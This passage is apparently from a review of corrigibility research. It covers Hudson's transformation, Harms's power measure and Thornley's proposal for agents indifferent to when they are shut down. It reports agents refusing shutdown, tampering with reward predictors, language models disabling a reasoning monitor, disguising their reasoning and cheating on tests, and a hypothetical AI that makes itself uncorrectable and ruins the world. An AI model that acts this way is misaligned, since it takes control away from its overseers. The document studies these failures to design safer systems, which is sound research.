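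This assumes that the designers know which actions create such agents. Hudson suggests that in the short term they could treat any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal as creating one. That rule would miss the building site's control software if the agent wrote it as an ordinary program.

### Paying before the action takes effect

An agent that estimates its own rewards may try to change the estimates. The delivery robot, for example, could give up 0.5 reward to tamper with its predictor. Hudson's agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. If the robot is rewarded this way, its predictor is still intact when it evaluates tampering, so it correctly values tampering at 5.5, less than the 6 for leaving the predictor alone.

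The tampering would inflate later rewards, but the agent gives these no weight because its discount factor is 0. If it valued them, it could gain by tampering now. It must also receive each reward before acting, because otherwise an action could inflate its own reward. The agent still takes account of the distant future, because Q already includes all the reward that the original goal would bring.

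Hudson proves that this protection holds even if training fails and the agent learns to value the reward signal itself instead of the actions it stands for. Any change to the agent's goal would still come too late to affect the current reward.

If the predictor's training rewards only accuracy, it might steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict, as an oracle can steer a decision-maker with false conditional forecasts. Hudson proposes making two predictors compete, the same remedy as for those oracles.

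### Tests in grid worlds and on language models

In the first experiment, a robot had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32, and each tile had a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel, and the robot could refuse its requests. The robot could also disable either tile by pressing that tile's button. The intended behaviour was to disable the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one. The table gives the percentage of 64 training runs in which the robot showed each behaviour when both tiles were active.

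| Training | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Accepted shutdown | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78 | 11 | 6 | 88 |
| Small reward for shutting down | 78 | 11 | 6 | 86 |
| Large reward for shutting down | 75 | 11 | 9 | 86 |
| Refusal impossible | 0 | 63 | 0 | 48 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 0 | 3 | 89 | 11 |

The tile worked only 90 per cent of the time, so an acceptance rate of 89 per cent is about as high as possible. When the designated tile was off, the transformed robot reached the goal in every run, so it hadn't simply learned to stop.

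The poor result for large rewards is weaker evidence about the incentive. That robot received 128 for shutting down, four times the value of the goal, so it would have accepted shutdown if it had learned to maximise its reward. Hudson's robot received its bonus for every action that accepted updates, which was probably easier to learn from than a rare reward for shutting down.

The second experiment tested a change of goal. An agent earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. The ordinary agent refused an update in about 95 per cent of episodes. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of episodes, depending on how much fruit there was. An agent that couldn't refuse updates avoided the supervised fruit and, when fruit was plentiful, picked about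 a third less ripe fruit than the ordinary agent. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but led to updates in only 74 per cent of episodes when it was scarce.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. In the instructions, he warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the instructions instead described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

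The models still cheated on about 92 per cent of the tasks. The transformation should produce this result, because it doesn't change the original goal of passing the tests. The experiment shows that models can follow a written description of the transformed goal, but not that training on the transformed reward would produce the same behaviour in a model without such instructions.

### Objections about training

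A reader of an earlier account of the method doubted that it suited modern training. The method adjusts the value of each action, but developers mostly train large models with policy gradients, which directly adjust the probability of choosing an action. Hudson replied that a second output of the same network can estimate the values. Training then samples several actions, averages their values and makes the better-than-average actions more likely. The robots in the grid worlds learned in roughly this way, which largely answers the objection in principle but doesn't show what the method would cost for a large model.

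The reader also objected that the method assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice will cause. Language models can reason in other ways, and training adjusts a whole policy rather than one decision at a time. This could weaken the protection against tampering, because an agent that treats its choices as evidence might reason that if it tampers with its predictor now, it probably did so at the last step too, so its current reward is already inflated. Hudson agreed that language models could reason this way but expected training to select against it by default. If it didn't, developers could explicitly train for causal reasoning, though Hudson was concerned that the result wouldn't be robust.

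The third objection was about safety while the agent is learning. To estimate what an action is worth if the agent refuses updates, developers have to run an agent that refuses them, and the reader thought this was feasible only in a simulation. Hudson answered that developers could start with a model that already understood the world well, and that training outside a simulation was dangerous for advanced AI in general.

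That is only partly right, because this method needs some real refusals to keep its estimates accurate. Hudson suggests making the refusals independent of one another, so that people can repeat an important request. If the agent refused one update in ten, three requests in a row would all fail only one time in 1,000. Each refusal still has a downside, as does each erasure used to train a counterfactual oracle, and a refusal could mean a failed shutdown.

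### Measuring a person's power

The corrigibility transformation works on almost any goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) instead proposes giving an AI a single overriding goal, to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. To maximise such a goal by calculation, the AI would need a measure of how much power a person has, and Harms proposed one in 2024.

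On this account, a person has power if their values shape the world through their actions. To measure this, Harms draws two sets of values, *v* and *v*′, independently from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. The person's surroundings, including the AI, react as if the person's true values were *v*′. The measure compares what happens if the person acts on *v* with what happens if they act on *v*′, and judges both outcomes by *v*:

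power = E(*v*(outcome if they act on *v*)) − E(*v*(outcome if they act on *v*′)).

Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. If she acted on random values, she would be equally likely to get each food, and the average value to her would be 13.3.

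| What the servants do | Alice acts on her values | Alice acts on random values | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she ordered 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she ordered | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her order and read her wishes from her face | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

In the last row, the servants see the wishes that belong to *v*′ in both cases, so her order makes no difference. In reality she would always get pizza, but she would have no power over her diet. The measure also gives zero if an AI forces her to order pizza whatever she wants, because her values then have no effect on her actions.

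Harms fixed the distribution in advance to keep the AI from changing it. If the measure drew *v*′ from the values people were actually likely to have, an AI could often raise their measured power by making their values more random.

The full objective has a second reference point, a policy of doing nothing. It multiplies the increase in power relative to that policy by how closely people's values match those they would have had under it. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage an AI from even discussing the history of philosophy, in case somebody changed their mind. A reader added that it would also stop the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, since they would have been manipulated if the AI had done nothing. Harms agreed, and thought the AI might even manipulate people on the manipulators' behalf, which is the kind of offsetting that an inaction baseline encourages.

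Harms's partial answer was to shorten the comparison, much as the stepwise baseline does. In this version, a quantum coin has a tiny chance of freezing the AI for one minute, and the reference values are those people would have if the AI froze now. The AI could then build somebody a fortress against propaganda when asked, because their values would hardly change in a minute.

### An objective that rewards ruin

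In 2025 Harms described a more serious flaw. Harms assumes that people's actions reveal the values behind them and that the AI can bring about any outcome. The AI can then compare a person's true values with the values their action suggests. Under these assumptions, one policy scores higher than doing what the action asks, which Harms had expected the measure to favour. The AI following this policy does what the action asks when the action and the true values disagree, but when they agree it makes the world as bad as possible by the standards of as many values as it can.

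For example, suppose a person is equally likely to love pizza or cake. They value their favourite at 1, the other food at 0 and a ruined world at −10.

| Values drawn | Probability | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* and *v*′ are the same | 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| *v* and *v*′ differ | 1/2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When the two draws are the same, the terms cancel, so ruining the world doesn't lower the AI's score. When they differ, the first term contains a person whose action doesn't match their true values, so the AI obeys. But the second term always contains a person who has the values *v*′ and acts on them. The AI ruins that world because doing so reduces the amount subtracted and raises the score.

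People who love pizza usually order pizza. When people's actions match their values like this, this AI ruins the world. It could do so by making itself impossible to correct and then turning as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

The factory agent exploited a minus sign in the same way when it sabotaged a hypothetical factory. Harms drew nearly the same lesson about minus signs as Arbital and applied it even to hypothetical human values.

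The simplest fix is to drop the second term and maximise only the value of the outcome when people act on their values. In the example, the obedient AI would score 1 and the ruinous one −4.5. But Harms saw that when somebody's words are ambiguous, the AI might serve whatever values are most typical. Since power is useful for most purposes, the AI might gather power until the person made their wishes clear.

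Another fix is to draw a third set of values, *v*\*, and use it for the surroundings in the second term. The person in that term still acts on *v*′, but the AI now sees *v*\* as their true values. The action and the apparent values are therefore equally likely to match in both terms. In the example, the obedient AI scores 0.5 and the ruinous one 0.25, so the ruinous AI no longer scores higher.

However, the measure still contains the minus sign. Suppose the AI can serve each food in a form that people who love that food value at 1 but everyone else values at −10. An AI that always obeyed the order but served the food in this form would score 5.5. The measure would reward it for making each person's choice terrible for people with other values. Harms had described this possibility as somewhat worrying in 2024, before finding the larger flaw. Harms also found the second repair complicated and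 doubted that it captured what power means.

Harms therefore discarded the formula and kept it only as a warning. Other researchers had read the proposal without noticing the problem, though few had examined the mathematics closely. Harms still considers corrigibility a promising single goal for an AI. The flaw in the formula doesn't refute that, but it leaves the goal without a definition that an AI could safely maximise.

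### No preference between longer and shorter lives

Thornley's 2025 proposal describes an agent's possible histories as trajectories, whose length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. This requires neither a payment nor a subtraction. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

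Suppose an agent makes paperclips. If shutdown comes at step 5 either way, it prefers making three paperclips to making two. But it has no preference between either of these and making 1,000 paperclips before a shutdown at step 10. No single utility scale can represent this, because 1,000 paperclips would have to be worth the same as three and the same as two. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete. Earlier theorems on shutdown imply that an agent will nearly always have some preference about when it shuts down, but they assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to this agent.

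Thornley thinks it is easy to answer the worry that an agent choosing at random between lengths would resist shutdown half the time. In practice, an agent chooses between lotteries over trajectories, and two lotteries count as having the same length if they give nonzero probability to the same set of lengths. Resisting shutdown and allowing it will usually both leave some chance of every length, so the agent can prefer one to the other.

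Thornley proves that, together with some further conditions, preferences of this kind lead the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. For example, suppose an agent expects 2 if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, and each is equally likely. By spending 1, it can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10 per cent. An ordinary agent compares

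allowing shutdown: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6;

resisting it: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2.

An agent that always gives the two lengths equal weight still gets 6 for allowing shutdown, but only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 for resisting, so it prefers to allow shutdown. This holds whatever the agent values, even if training has left it with a useless goal such as making paperclips.

Hudson objects that ignoring probabilities can reduce the agent's performance, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose one plan is worth 10 whether shutdown comes early or late, while another is worth 0 after an early shutdown and 21 after a late one. With equal weights, the agent chooses the second plan, which scores 10.5, even if the chance of a late shutdown is one in a million. The fixed weights also allow news management if the agent conditions its expectations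 on trajectory length. The delivery robot's device would make long trajectories look better, because the robot would keep running only after good news.

The proposal also depends on training agents to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley's method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and hides from them which lengths they chose before. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked on simple reinforcement-learning agents. Thornley argues that this behaviour should be easier to instil than good values or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, both of which depend on complicated human preferences.

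A series of trades can leave agents with incomplete preferences paying for something they could have had for free. This risk might give them a reason to complete their preferences. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but that matters little here as long as developers can train an agent to do it.
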